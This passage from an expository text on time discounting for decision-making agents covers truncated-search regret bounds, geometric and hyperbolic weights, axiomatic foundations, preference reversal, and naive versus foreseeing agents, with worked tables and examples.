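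Cutting off a long horizon is a larger disturbance. Suppose that the true weights $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ are summable and attached to dates, but the agent can only search $N$ steps ahead, so that it acts on a moving window of them. Each new decision brings one further date into the window, namely step $k+N$ at decision $k+1$, so neighbouring vectors differ by just $d_{k+N}$. Adding these up over the $N-1$ revisions that can affect rewards in the first window gives

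$$\text{regret} \le d_{N+1} + d_{N+2} + \cdots + d_{2N-1}$$

This is the bound on shallow planning from the previous section, except that Lattimore and Hutter's printed sum starts and ends one term earlier, which makes their bound slightly weaker when the weights are falling. It was already well known that a deep enough search gives nearly the right answer at a single step. The theorem also shows that the errors of successive steps do not accumulate badly.

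For geometric weights, the bound is slightly less than $\gamma^N$ as a share of the weight inside the first window. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 46% for a search of 14 steps (the effective horizon), 4.8% for 59 steps and 0.6% for 100. The bound therefore gives no strong guarantee for a search that stops at the effective horizon.

In their runs with geometric weights, where the planner stopped after ten steps, Lamont and colleagues counted no inconsistent actions at any discount factor. Their count is slightly less strict than the formal definition because it compares each action only with the plan made one step earlier. They chose this because the far end of a plan often depends on where the search stops. Some of the patient agents' recorded plans consisted of five more steps towards the large reward and then five small rewards, because the next large reward was just beyond the ten steps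 searched. The agents never took those small rewards. By the time they were due, the search had reached the next large reward, and the agents carried on towards it. This counts as a change of plan under the formal definition, but it left the agents better off.

The guarantee weakens with age if the agent's true horizon grows. With the age-indexed weights $1/(t(t+1))$ and a search of 100 steps, the bound at decision 1 is 0.5% of the weight inside the window. At decision 1,000, where the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, the bound is 83%. The weights are then nearly flat across the search, and the agent is close to the moving-window agent that never accepts. To stay close to consistent, the agent would have to search further ahead as it ages.

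## Geometric weights: the same horizon at every age

Geometric weights shrink by the same factor at every step of delay. The designer picks a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, and decision $k$ gives the reward at step $t$ the weight

$$d^k_t = \gamma^{\,t-k}$$

Much of the appeal of geometric weights comes from Strotz's result that no other weights that depend only on delay let an agent keep to its plans in every environment. Some papers write the weights as $\gamma^t$, with $t$ counted from the start of the agent's life. This multiplies every entry of vector $k$ by the same factor, $\gamma^k$, so the agent makes the same choices.

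### One equation for every step

Write $R_t$ for the expected reward at step $t$ under some policy. Every term after the first contains a factor of $\gamma$, which we can take outside a bracket:

$$R_k + \gamma R_{k+1} + \gamma^2 R_{k+2} + \cdots = R_k + \gamma\,\big(R_{k+1} + \gamma R_{k+2} + \cdots\big)$$

The bracket is the value of carrying on from the next step. The value of a policy is therefore the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value one step later:

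$$V^{\pi}(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_k + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h_{<k+1}) \,\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The best policy satisfies it too, with the action at step $k$ chosen to maximize the right-hand side. If an agent already knows the best value of every situation it might reach next, it only has to compare its options one step ahead.

Other weights attached to dates have a similar equation, but the factor changes from step to step, so the agent has to keep track of the date. With geometric weights the factor is always $\gamma$, so an agent that returns to an earlier state faces the same problem again, however old it is, provided the state determines what can happen next.

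### From one-step myopia to far-sightedness

After $h$ steps, a share $\gamma^h$ of the weight remains. This share reaches one half at

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

and the effective horizon is this number rounded up. The formula doesn't contain $k$, so the horizon is the same at every age.

A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps instead. Hutter calls this the quasi-horizon and defines it for any weights as the total remaining weight divided by the weight on the immediate reward. For $\gamma$ near 1, the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps hold about 63% of the weight, so this horizon is about 1.44 times as long as the half-weight horizon.

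| $\gamma$ | Share on the immediate reward | Steps holding half the weight | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Steps holding 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 | 10 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13.5 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 100 | 298 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 1,000 | 2,994 |

At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is the one-step agent. At $\gamma = 0.1$ it is close to that, since a reward one step away must be more than ten times as large as an immediate one to be worth waiting for. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 100 steps away still has about 90% of the weight of an immediate one.

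Small changes in $\gamma$ have the largest effect when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising $\gamma$ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, unending stream of rewards by over 10%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.500 to 0.501 increases that value by only 0.2%.

An agent's horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step as well as on $\gamma$. If an agent acts once a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, half its weight falls on rewards in the next 69 seconds. If it acts ten times a second with the same $\gamma$, half falls on rewards in the next 7 seconds. To keep the original horizon, the designer would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.999.

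### When a geometric agent takes the growing offer

Seen from decision 1, taking the growing offer at step $n$ is worth $\gamma^{n-1}\, n/(n+1)$:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Value with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.500 | 0.600 | **0.608** | 0.583 | 0.547 |
| Value with $\gamma = 0.5$ | **0.500** | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.052 |

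With $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent plans to accept at step 3, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it accepts at once. The more patient agent later follows its plan. At decision 2, accepting is worth 0.667 and waiting for step 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it waits. At decision 3, accepting is worth 0.75 and waiting for step 4 is worth 0.72, so it accepts.

For other values of $\gamma$, we can use the condition from the first section. Step $n+1$ is better than step $n$ when $\gamma > 1 - 1/(n+1)^2$, which rearranges to

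$$n+1 < \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

The agent waits while the next step's number is below this bound. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound is 4.47, so it accepts at step 4. With 0.99 the bound is exactly 10, which makes steps 9 and 10 equally good. With 0.999 the agent accepts at step 31 and gets a payoff of 0.969. It accepts this early, despite an effective horizon of 693 steps, because waiting another step would raise the payoff by less than 0.1%.

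Every geometric agent therefore collects something, unlike an agent with a moving window of two or more steps. How much it collects depends on $\gamma$, so it matters whether there is a good reason to choose one value over another, or to use a constant factor at all.

### Death, interest and convenience

Lattimore and Hutter mention three justifications: a constant risk of death, a fixed interest rate, and analytic simplicity.

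Suppose the agent cares equally about all the rewards it lives to receive, but has a chance $1-\gamma$ of dying between each step and the next. It is still alive $t-k$ steps from now with probability $\gamma^{t-k}$, so the expected value of a reward at that time is the reward times its geometric weight. The horizon figures then describe the agent's lifespan. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it lives for 100 steps on average and has an even chance of surviving for 69.

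The argument holds only if the risk is the same at every age and doesn't depend on what the agent does. The first condition often fails because machines wear out. If the risk changes with age, the right weight on a reward is the product of the survival probabilities for each step up to that reward. These weights are age-indexed and time consistent, but not geometric. A fixed lifetime is the extreme case, where the risk is zero before step $m$ and one at step $m$.

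If the risk depends on the agent's actions, no list of weights can represent it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The dangerous action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. An agent that used the same weights but left the danger out of its model of the environment would value the dangerous policy at 2 and choose it.

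Wyeth and Hutter model death as part of the environment and keep the discount weights separate. This seems better, because an agent can then act to avoid dying. An agent whose model already includes the risk of death shouldn't also discount for it, since that would count the risk twice.

The argument from interest is that if a bank pays interest at rate $i$ per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth only $1/(1+i)$ now. Setting $\gamma = 1/(1+i)$ gives geometric weights, with $\gamma \approx 0.952$ for an interest rate of 5%. But this only works for rewards the agent can lend and borrow, and in the model used here the agent cannot put a reward in a bank. If the agent does manage money, the bank is part of its environment. Money that arrives early then grows and leads to larger rewards later, so the agent already has a reason to want it early. The argument also requires the interest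 rate to stay fixed.

Of the three reasons for using geometric weights, convenience best matches why people have actually used them. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so values are always finite, and the same Bellman equation holds at every step. Pitis observes that people have historically discounted at a constant rate for practical reasons, and that nobody had established that doing so suits general-purpose agents. Easier mathematics is a good reason to study geometric agents, but it doesn't determine which $\gamma$ to use or show whether a designer's real preferences have this form.

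### Axioms that lead to a constant factor

A more ambitious approach starts with preferences instead of weights. One lists conditions that any reasonable preferences should meet, then proves that only a discounted sum can represent preferences that meet them. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took this approach to preferences over endless streams of consumption. He assumed continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst stream, and derived impatience from these assumptions, at least for broad classes of streams.

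Stationarity is the main assumption behind geometric weights. It requires that if two streams begin with the same item, removing that item and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better. In the example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Koopmans's original argument had technical flaws, including an unintended implication that utility is bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) repaired it in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. They show that two main conditions, together with some technical ones, are equivalent to a discounted sum with a single constant factor. The main conditions are that preferences are stationary and that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what happens afterwards.

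If the agent uses a weighted sum, stationarity makes the factor constant for much the same reason that consistency does with sliding weights. Moving every reward one step later must not change the ranking, so the weights from $d_2$ onward must be a multiple of the whole list.

Stationarity differs from time consistency. It compares an agent's preferences at a single decision, while time consistency compares them across decisions. An agent with the age-indexed weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on prefers a reward of 0.4 at step 1 to a reward of 1 at step 2, but prefers the larger reward if both come a step later. It violates stationarity yet never abandons a plan, so stationarity is unnecessary if the only goal is an agent that keeps to its plans. Stationarity is also doubtful as a description of people, and Bleichrodt and colleagues call it empirically the most critical condition in Koopmans's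 model.

Sensitivity requires that a change in the first period alone can change the ranking. HET Website defends this on ethical grounds, as protecting each generation from being outweighed by an infinite future. Without discounting, a planner could justify starving one generation to secure tiny gains for all later ones. Discounting makes the total of those gains finite, although a planner with $\gamma$ close enough to 1 might still accept the sacrifice.

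These axioms don't determine the value of $\gamma$. A planner with a discount factor of 0.1 satisfies them, and so does one with 0.999.

### Axioms that let the factor vary

Without the assumption of a weighted sum, stationarity alone doesn't force a constant discount factor. In *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, Epstein (1983) studied preferences over random streams of consumption. He assumed that these preferences are stationary and that preferences about the future don't depend on past consumption. The result is a discounted sum whose factor can change with the amount consumed in each period. To get a constant factor, he also had to assume that preferences over risks in the first two periods don't depend on later consumption. Assuming this for the first period alone isn't enough.

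An example shows why that condition matters. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 now and multiplies the value of the future by 0.9, while another gives 0.8 now and multiplies it by 0.5. If the future is worth 0.5, the options are worth 0.95 and 1.05, so the second is better. If the future is worth 1, they are worth 1.4 and 1.3, so the first is better. The choice today depends on how good the future will be, even though neither option changes what happens in it. With a constant factor, the future adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

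Pitis reaches a varying factor from axioms designed for reinforcement learning. The setting has states and actions, and preferences apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones behind expected utility. The other three require that actions the agent will never get to take make no difference, that what happens in the first $n$ steps settles the value of a policy as $n$ grows, and that preferences over plans stay the same before and after an action (dynamic consistency). They imply

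$$U(s, a\Pi) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big]$$

where $U(s,a\Pi)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$, and $s'$ is the next state. The proof fixes a state and an action. By dynamic consistency, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all later policies, and all gambles over them, in the same way. Two such utilities can differ only by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. The constant is the reward $\mathcal{R}$ and the multiplier is the discount factor $\Gamma$. Nothing in the axioms makes the multiplier the same for different states or actions.

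Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can take a high, middle or low path, and it can jump down but never climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and routes that include jumps have their own utilities. In a three-state model with a fixed discount factor, the utilities of the routes with jumps determine the reward for each step on a path, and these rewards determine the value of staying on it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the high path has value −30 and staying on the middle path has value −20, which reverses their order. Every other fixed factor below 1 also reverses it. These preferences may not be realistic, but they violate none of the seven axioms.

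The discount factor can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run. Epstein's axioms rule this out because repeating such an action forever would make utility unbounded. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess agent has no reason to evaluate an endless series of the same opening move.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over whole histories. They add one axiom to those of expected utility, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that putting a given transition (one observation and one action) in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor $\gamma$ that depends only on the transition. They prove that preferences meet these axioms exactly when

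$$u(\tau \cdot h) = r(\tau) + \gamma(\tau)\, u(h)$$

for a transition $\tau$ followed by a history $h$. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual geometric weights, but the axiom doesn't require it. If the factor is zero on the last transition of each episode, nothing after the episode counts. A stronger axiom called additivity does force a constant, but the constant is 1, which means no discounting at all. So a constant factor strictly between 0 and 1 has to be assumed separately, for instance through Koopmans's conditions.

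Bowling and colleagues use state-dependent factors, adopting a formalism that Martha White proposed in 2017 to describe episodic and continuing tasks in the same way. *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes state-dependent discounting for reinforcement learning. Such factors don't fit in a discount matrix, because the weight on a reward depends on what happens before it arrives. As long as the factors don't exceed 1, we can still treat them as risks of death that vary with state and action. In the perilous environment, for example, the dangerous action in effect lowers the factor from its usual 1/2 to 1/4.

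Pitis also shows that, for any fixed $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, the designer can choose rewards that give the same best policy, with the same value in every state, as the original preferences. With $\gamma = 0$, this means giving the agent the whole long-run utility of each action as an immediate reward. To calculate these rewards, though, the designer must already know the utility of acting optimally. The match also holds only for the best policy. Inferior policies may be ranked in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters for any agent that never finds the best policy.

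### Every fixed horizon is too short for some task

The main objection to geometric weights, due to Hutter, is that for any value of $\gamma$, some task needs a longer horizon. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.01 now or 1 after $n$ steps. It waits only if $\gamma^n > 0.01$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ means at most 458 steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends this to 4,602 steps, but the agent still won't wait 5,000. The limit doesn't grow with age, so after a million steps the agent is exactly as impatient as it was at the start. The same limit can also make a learning agent stop exploring too soon.

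The designer can set $\gamma$ to suit the task. Setting $\gamma = 2^{-1/H}$ puts half the weight on the first $H$ steps, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.993 for 100 steps. This works well in the growing offer, because for any payoff below 1, some $\gamma$ makes the agent wait for at least that much. The objection is therefore weak for a system built to play one game.

This problem is more serious for an agent meant to act in environments that nobody has described in advance. The designer has to fix $\gamma$ beforehand (Hutter asks "but how?"), even though the agent would have to learn how far ahead it needs to look. Letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 doesn't solve the problem either, since the limiting policy can perform very badly.

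The designer also cannot start with a low factor and raise it later without causing inconsistency. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans to take the growing offer at step 3, and the operator raises the factor to 0.99 just before then. The agent now waits until step 9 or 10. By its original weights, this delay reduces the value of its behaviour from 0.608 to 0.387. If the operator keeps raising the factor in this way, the agent may never accept.

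The designer can avoid this by building the change into the weights from the start, so that they fall by 10% per step up to step 3 and by 1% per step after that. The agent would then plan at decision 1 to accept at step 9 or 10, and keep to that plan. But these weights are no longer geometric, and the agent's horizon now depends on its age.

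## Hyperbolic weights and agents that foresee their own change of mind

Hyperbolic weights fall steeply over the first few steps of delay and then more and more slowly:

$$d^k_t = \frac{1}{1+\kappa(t-k)}$$

The positive number $\kappa$ sets how steeply the weights fall. With $\kappa = 1$ the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the second reward counts half as much as the first, but the eleventh counts 10/11 as much as the tenth. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the agent more patient. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the weight takes ten steps to fall to one half.

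Hyperbolic weights depend only on delay and aren't geometric, so by the characterisation theorem they are time inconsistent. Psychologists and economists use them mainly to describe how people and animals discount future rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence of hyperbolic discounting in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and notes that researchers still dispute how accurate the model is.

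A hyperbolic agent can be more impatient than a geometric one over short delays and more patient over long ones. With $\kappa = 1$, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, whereas with $\gamma = 0.8$ every step reduces it by 20%. From a delay of four steps onward, each further step reduces the hyperbolic weight by less than 20%. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows the effect with an agent that must commit to one of six targets on a grid. If the agent cares only about the expected payoff, it chooses the nearest target under hyperbolic weights and the second nearest under geometric weights. If it is strongly risk-averse, it chooses a guaranteed 20 at a delay of 7 steps under geometric weights, but under hyperbolic weights it chooses the farthest target, which yields 30 or 40 at a delay of 11.

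The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so hyperbolic weights aren't summable, and an unending stream of constant rewards has infinite value. One remedy is to allow only environments in which rewards fade or stop. Another is to raise the denominator to a power $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$d^k_t = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa(t-k))^{\beta}}$$

This variant is summable, and Lattimore and Hutter note that it behaves much like the original when $\beta$ is close to 1. Its effective horizon, the number of steps that holds half the total weight, is roughly $(2^{1/(\beta-1)}-1)/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, that is about 10 steps for $\beta = 2$ and about 10,000 for $\beta = 1.1$. For $\beta = 1$, no finite number of steps holds half the weight. As with all delay-indexed weights, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages.

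### Preference reversal

Suppose an agent with $\kappa = 1$ per day must choose between a reward of 100 on one day and 110 on the next. The table shows what each reward is worth to the agent, depending on how far off the smaller one is.

| Days until the 100 | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 |

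Thirty days ahead, the agent prefers to wait for the 110. With ten days to go it still prefers to wait, with nine it is indifferent, and with eight it prefers the 100. The offer hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing new, but the extra day of waiting reduces the later reward's weight by a larger fraction when that day is near. Since 100 is 10/11 of 110, the agent waits only while the later reward has more than 10/11 of the earlier one's weight.

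A geometric agent never reverses its preference in this way. The later reward always has $\gamma$ times the weight of the earlier one, so at every distance the agent prefers the 110 if $\gamma$ is above 10/11 and the 100 if it is below.

Many people do reverse their preference. Green, Fristoe and Myerson reported in 1994 that people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks. Any $\kappa$ above 0.5 per week, or about 0.07 per day, produces both choices. The table's value of 1 per day keeps the arithmetic easy but is much steeper. An agent with that $\kappa$ would give a reward a year away only 1/366 of the weight of an immediate one. No single $\kappa$ fits all of a person's choices, because people discount large and small sums at different rates, as Fedus and colleagues point out. Someone who reverses over \$1 million and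 \$1.1 million might not do so over \$1 and \$1.10.

An agent can also keep reversing its plans indefinitely. Lamont and colleagues ran hyperbolic agents in the simulation described in the first section, where an agent could collect 4 at once or work towards 1,000 over several steps. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and start on the long route at the next step. It preferred this plan because one more step of delay only slightly reduces the value of a large reward that is already several steps away, while an immediate reward isn't discounted at all. The agent made the same plan 200 times and never started on the long route, so it earned 792 instead of 33,000. The value of $\kappa$ at which this happened is not very informative, because larger values of $\kappa$ produced more patient behaviour in these runs, the reverse of what the formula implies.

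### Hyperbolic weights in the growing offer

An inconsistent agent doesn't break every plan. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the agent values each date for taking the growing offer as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from decision 1 | 0.500 | 0.606 | **0.625** | 0.615 | 0.595 |
| Seen from decision 2 | – | 0.667 | **0.682** | 0.667 | 0.641 |
| Seen from decision 3 | – | – | **0.750** | 0.727 | 0.694 |

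It plans at decision 1 to accept at step 3, still agrees at decision 2, and accepts at step 3.

An agent that discounts slightly more steeply does change its mind. With $\kappa = 0.13$, the agent also plans at decision 1 to accept at step 3, because that is worth 0.595 and accepting at step 2 is worth 0.590. At decision 2, accepting immediately is worth 0.667 and waiting is worth 0.75/1.13 = 0.664, so the agent accepts one step earlier than planned. The change loses less than 1% of the plan's value, measured by the agent's original weights.

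Unlike the moving-window agent, which postpones endlessly, the hyperbolic agent accepts early because the immediate payoff gains weight relative to the next one as the date arrives. The harm is also much smaller, since the inequality from the first section implies that, for any $\kappa$, a hyperbolic agent accepts at most one step before the date it first planned. It always accepts eventually, even though its weights have an infinite sum.

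### An unknown risk of death

One explanation for hyperbolic weights extends the argument that a constant risk of death leads to geometric weights. The risk may be to the reward rather than the agent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of one animal raiding another's food store and a debtor defaulting on a loan.

In 1998, Peter Sozou considered an agent that knows the risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is. Suppose $\gamma$, the probability of surviving each step, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The probability of surviving one step is the average, 0.7. The probability of surviving ten steps is the average of $0.5^{10}$ and $0.9^{10}$, about 0.175, and nearly all of it comes from the case where $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that survives ten steps therefore probably faces the lower risk, and has about a 90% chance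 of surviving the eleventh. So the weight falls by 30% over the first step but by only about 10% over the eleventh.

To get an exact hyperbola, write the survival probability per step as $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the hazard rate. Let the agent's beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $\kappa$, so that low hazards are the most likely and high ones become steadily less so. The probability of surviving $n$ steps is then the average of $e^{-\lambda n}$ over these beliefs:

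$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\, e^{-\lambda n}\, d\lambda \;=\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{n+1/\kappa} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\kappa n}$$

A hyperbolic weight is thus a mixture of geometric weights. When $\kappa = 1$, every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of $\gamma^n$ is $1/(n+1)$. The weight depends on the agent's beliefs about the hazard. If the agent instead thinks that every hazard between 0 and $\kappa$ is equally likely, the weight is $(1-e^{-\kappa n})/(\kappa n)$.

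*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* states that the argument assumes both that the subjective probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay and that the reward's value equals its expected value. The second assumption rules out impatience in the sense of a dislike of waiting for a reward that is certain to come.

The argument explains the weights at one decision, but it doesn't explain why the agent should slide them along. Survival is evidence about the hazard. An agent that has reached decision $k$ should believe that the hazard is lower than it first thought, and Bayes' rule gives it another exponential distribution, with mean $\kappa/(1+\kappa(k-1))$. Using this mean in place of $\kappa$, its weights at decision $k$ are

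$$\frac{1+\kappa(k-1)}{1+\kappa(t-1)}$$

The numerator is the same for every future reward, so these weights are a multiple of the ones at decision 1. The agent that learns from its own survival is therefore time consistent. In the example with 100 and 110, it prefers the 110 when it compares them thirty days in advance. After surviving the thirty days, it values 110 tomorrow at 106.6 and still prefers it to 100 today. The agent would have sliding hyperbolic weights only if it returned to its original beliefs at every decision, ignoring that it is still alive.

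### Teaching a learning agent to discount hyperbolically

Fedus and colleagues turned Sozou's argument into a method for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how valuable each action is. Standard methods rely on a Bellman equation with a constant discount factor, which doesn't hold for hyperbolic weights. They therefore had the network learn many values for each action at once, one for each of a range of discount factors. Each value obeys its own Bellman equation, and a weighted sum of the values approximates the hyperbolic value, just as the integral above turns geometric weights into a hyperbola.

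They first tested this in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. The $i$-th path has length $i^2$ and ends in a reward of $i$, so better rewards take disproportionately longer to reach. The agent may die on the way, and it doesn't observe the hazard rate, which the environment draws at random at the start of each episode. When the agent's $\kappa$ matched the true distribution of hazards, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. With a single geometric factor the error was at least 0.566, although the agent still chose the right path with $\gamma = 0.975$.

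The advantage shrank when the agent's beliefs were wrong. Doubling $\kappa$ gave an error of 0.493 and halving it gave 0.814, which is worse than the best geometric agent's error when the hazards matched. When the hazards followed a uniform rather than exponential distribution, the hyperbolic error was 0.235 and the error for $\gamma = 0.975$ was 0.266. Pathworld also can't show how inconsistency harms an agent, because the agent makes only one decision and can't change its mind later.

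On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, in 14 of 19 games. But a second version, which learned values for all the discount factors and chose its actions with just one, did almost as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning about many horizons, which helps the network represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

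Moghimi and colleagues argue that the method fails to account for elapsed time, a problem Schultheis and others had noted in 2022. If the weights are counted from the start of the episode, the best action in a given state depends on how much time has passed, but Fedus and colleagues used the same policy at every step, as though each step were the first. Moghimi and colleagues instead fix the weights at the start and let the one-step factor change with the date. This turns the hyperbola into age-indexed weights, which are time consistent. Moghimi and colleagues report better results on Atari games than with the earlier method.

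The correction makes the calculation harder. The one-step factor approaches 1 over time, but the standard proof that repeated Bellman updates converge to the right values requires the factor to stay below some number less than 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore assume a finite, known horizon and calculate backwards from the end. For endless tasks, they use the general weights up to a planning horizon, then switch to a geometric policy and bound the resulting loss in value.

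### Noisy foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, explain the same behaviour without assuming impatience or a risk of death. Their agent counts all rewards equally but sees distant ones less clearly. They call this poor foresight "myopia", which is different from having short-sighted weights. In one of their examples, a driver hits a large pothole because it looked small from a distance, not because the driver didn't care about the near future.

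In the model, the agent imagines a reward that is $n$ steps away and gets an estimate equal to the true value $u$ plus random noise. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay and equals $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\, n$. The agent also knows that rewards of this kind have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. Combining the two by Bayes' rule, with normal distributions throughout, gives an average estimate of

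$$\mu + \frac{1}{1+\alpha n}\,(u-\mu) \qquad \text{with } \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

The noisier the estimate, the more the agent relies on the typical reward. If the typical reward is zero, the agent's average estimate of a reward $u$ that is $n$ steps away is $u/(1+\alpha n)$, which is the reward multiplied by a hyperbolic weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent estimates a reward of 100 that is ten steps away as 50 on average.

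The resemblance to discounting is weaker if the typical reward isn't zero. Suppose the typical reward is 1 and the agent is estimating a reward whose true value is 0.5, again ten steps away and with $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent's average estimate is 0.75, so it overvalues the distant reward, whereas real discounting would make that reward count for less than 0.5.

Gabaix and Laibson's agents also reverse their preferences, but because their estimates improve as the rewards get closer. They don't want to restrict their later choices, which will be better informed. The model predicts that people will seem more patient when they have experience of a choice or more time to think about it. A fixed list of weights can't easily explain the difference between two tasks in experiments by Blanchard and Hayden, which Gabaix and Laibson cite. Monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second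 in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a similar task that resembled foraging.

The two accounts lead to different advice for a designer. If hyperbolic behaviour comes from an unknown hazard, an agent that faces such a hazard has reason to use the same weights, at least for its first decision. If it comes from noisy foresight, copying the weights into an artificial agent would turn a forecasting error into a preference that better forecasting would no longer correct. Both accounts could be true of people at once, and Gabaix and Laibson say their mechanism exists alongside ordinary discounting.

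### Trusting a plan or foreseeing the change

The inconsistent agents discussed so far have all been naive, meaning they assume they will carry out their latest plan. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour the mixed policy.

An agent that knows its future weights can do better by predicting what it will actually do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game in which the agent at each time step is a separate player. The player at step $k$ chooses only the action at that step, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights $d^k$, so players at different steps may want different things.

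In their example, the first player's weights on the three rewards are 2, 1 and 2. The second player's weights are 3 on the second reward and 1 on the third. (Some rewards exceed 1 to keep the numbers simple.) At step 1 the agent can take 4 and receive nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and then get 3 at step 3.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
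|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues because 9 is the highest value in the first player's column. At step 2 it has the second player's weights and takes the 3, which is worth 5 by its original weights. The foreseeing agent starts from the end and works out that it would take the 3 at step 2, so continuing is worth 5. It therefore takes the 4, which is worth 8.

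This method of starting from the last decision and working back is called backward induction. It leaves the agent 3 better off than the naive agent, but still short of the 9 it wanted most. To close that gap, the agent would need precommitment, a way of restricting its own later choices. Binding itself to wait at step 2 would raise the value from 8 to 9. A unit of immediate reward has a weight of 2, so the agent would give up as much as half a unit at step 1 for such a restriction. A recovering alcoholic makes a similar sacrifice when he pours away his drink in the morning so that he can't drink it later.

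Only an agent that foresees a conflict will pay for precommitment. The naive agent won't, because it sees no need, and Gabaix and Laibson's agent won't, because it expects its later choice to be better. Paying for precommitment is therefore some evidence that a person's weights change, but a person who doesn't pay could either be naive or lack information.

Economists often study foreseeing agents with quasi-hyperbolic weights, which David Laibson introduced in this setting in 1997. The immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward $n$ steps later has weight $\beta\delta^n$, with both $\beta$ and $\delta$ below 1. The factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of every later reward by the same share, and $\delta$ adds geometric discounting. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.99$ per day, the agent prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow (100 against 65.3), but prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days (48.3 against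 44.4). A main finding of this work, described in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), is that agents with such weights save too little compared with geometric ones, even when they foresee their change of mind.

### A policy that no later self will abandon

Backward induction starts from the last decision, and an agent that lives forever has none. The more general idea is a subgame-perfect policy. After every possible history, including those the policy would never lead to, the player whose turn it is does at least as well by its own weights following the policy as taking any other action, provided every later player follows it.

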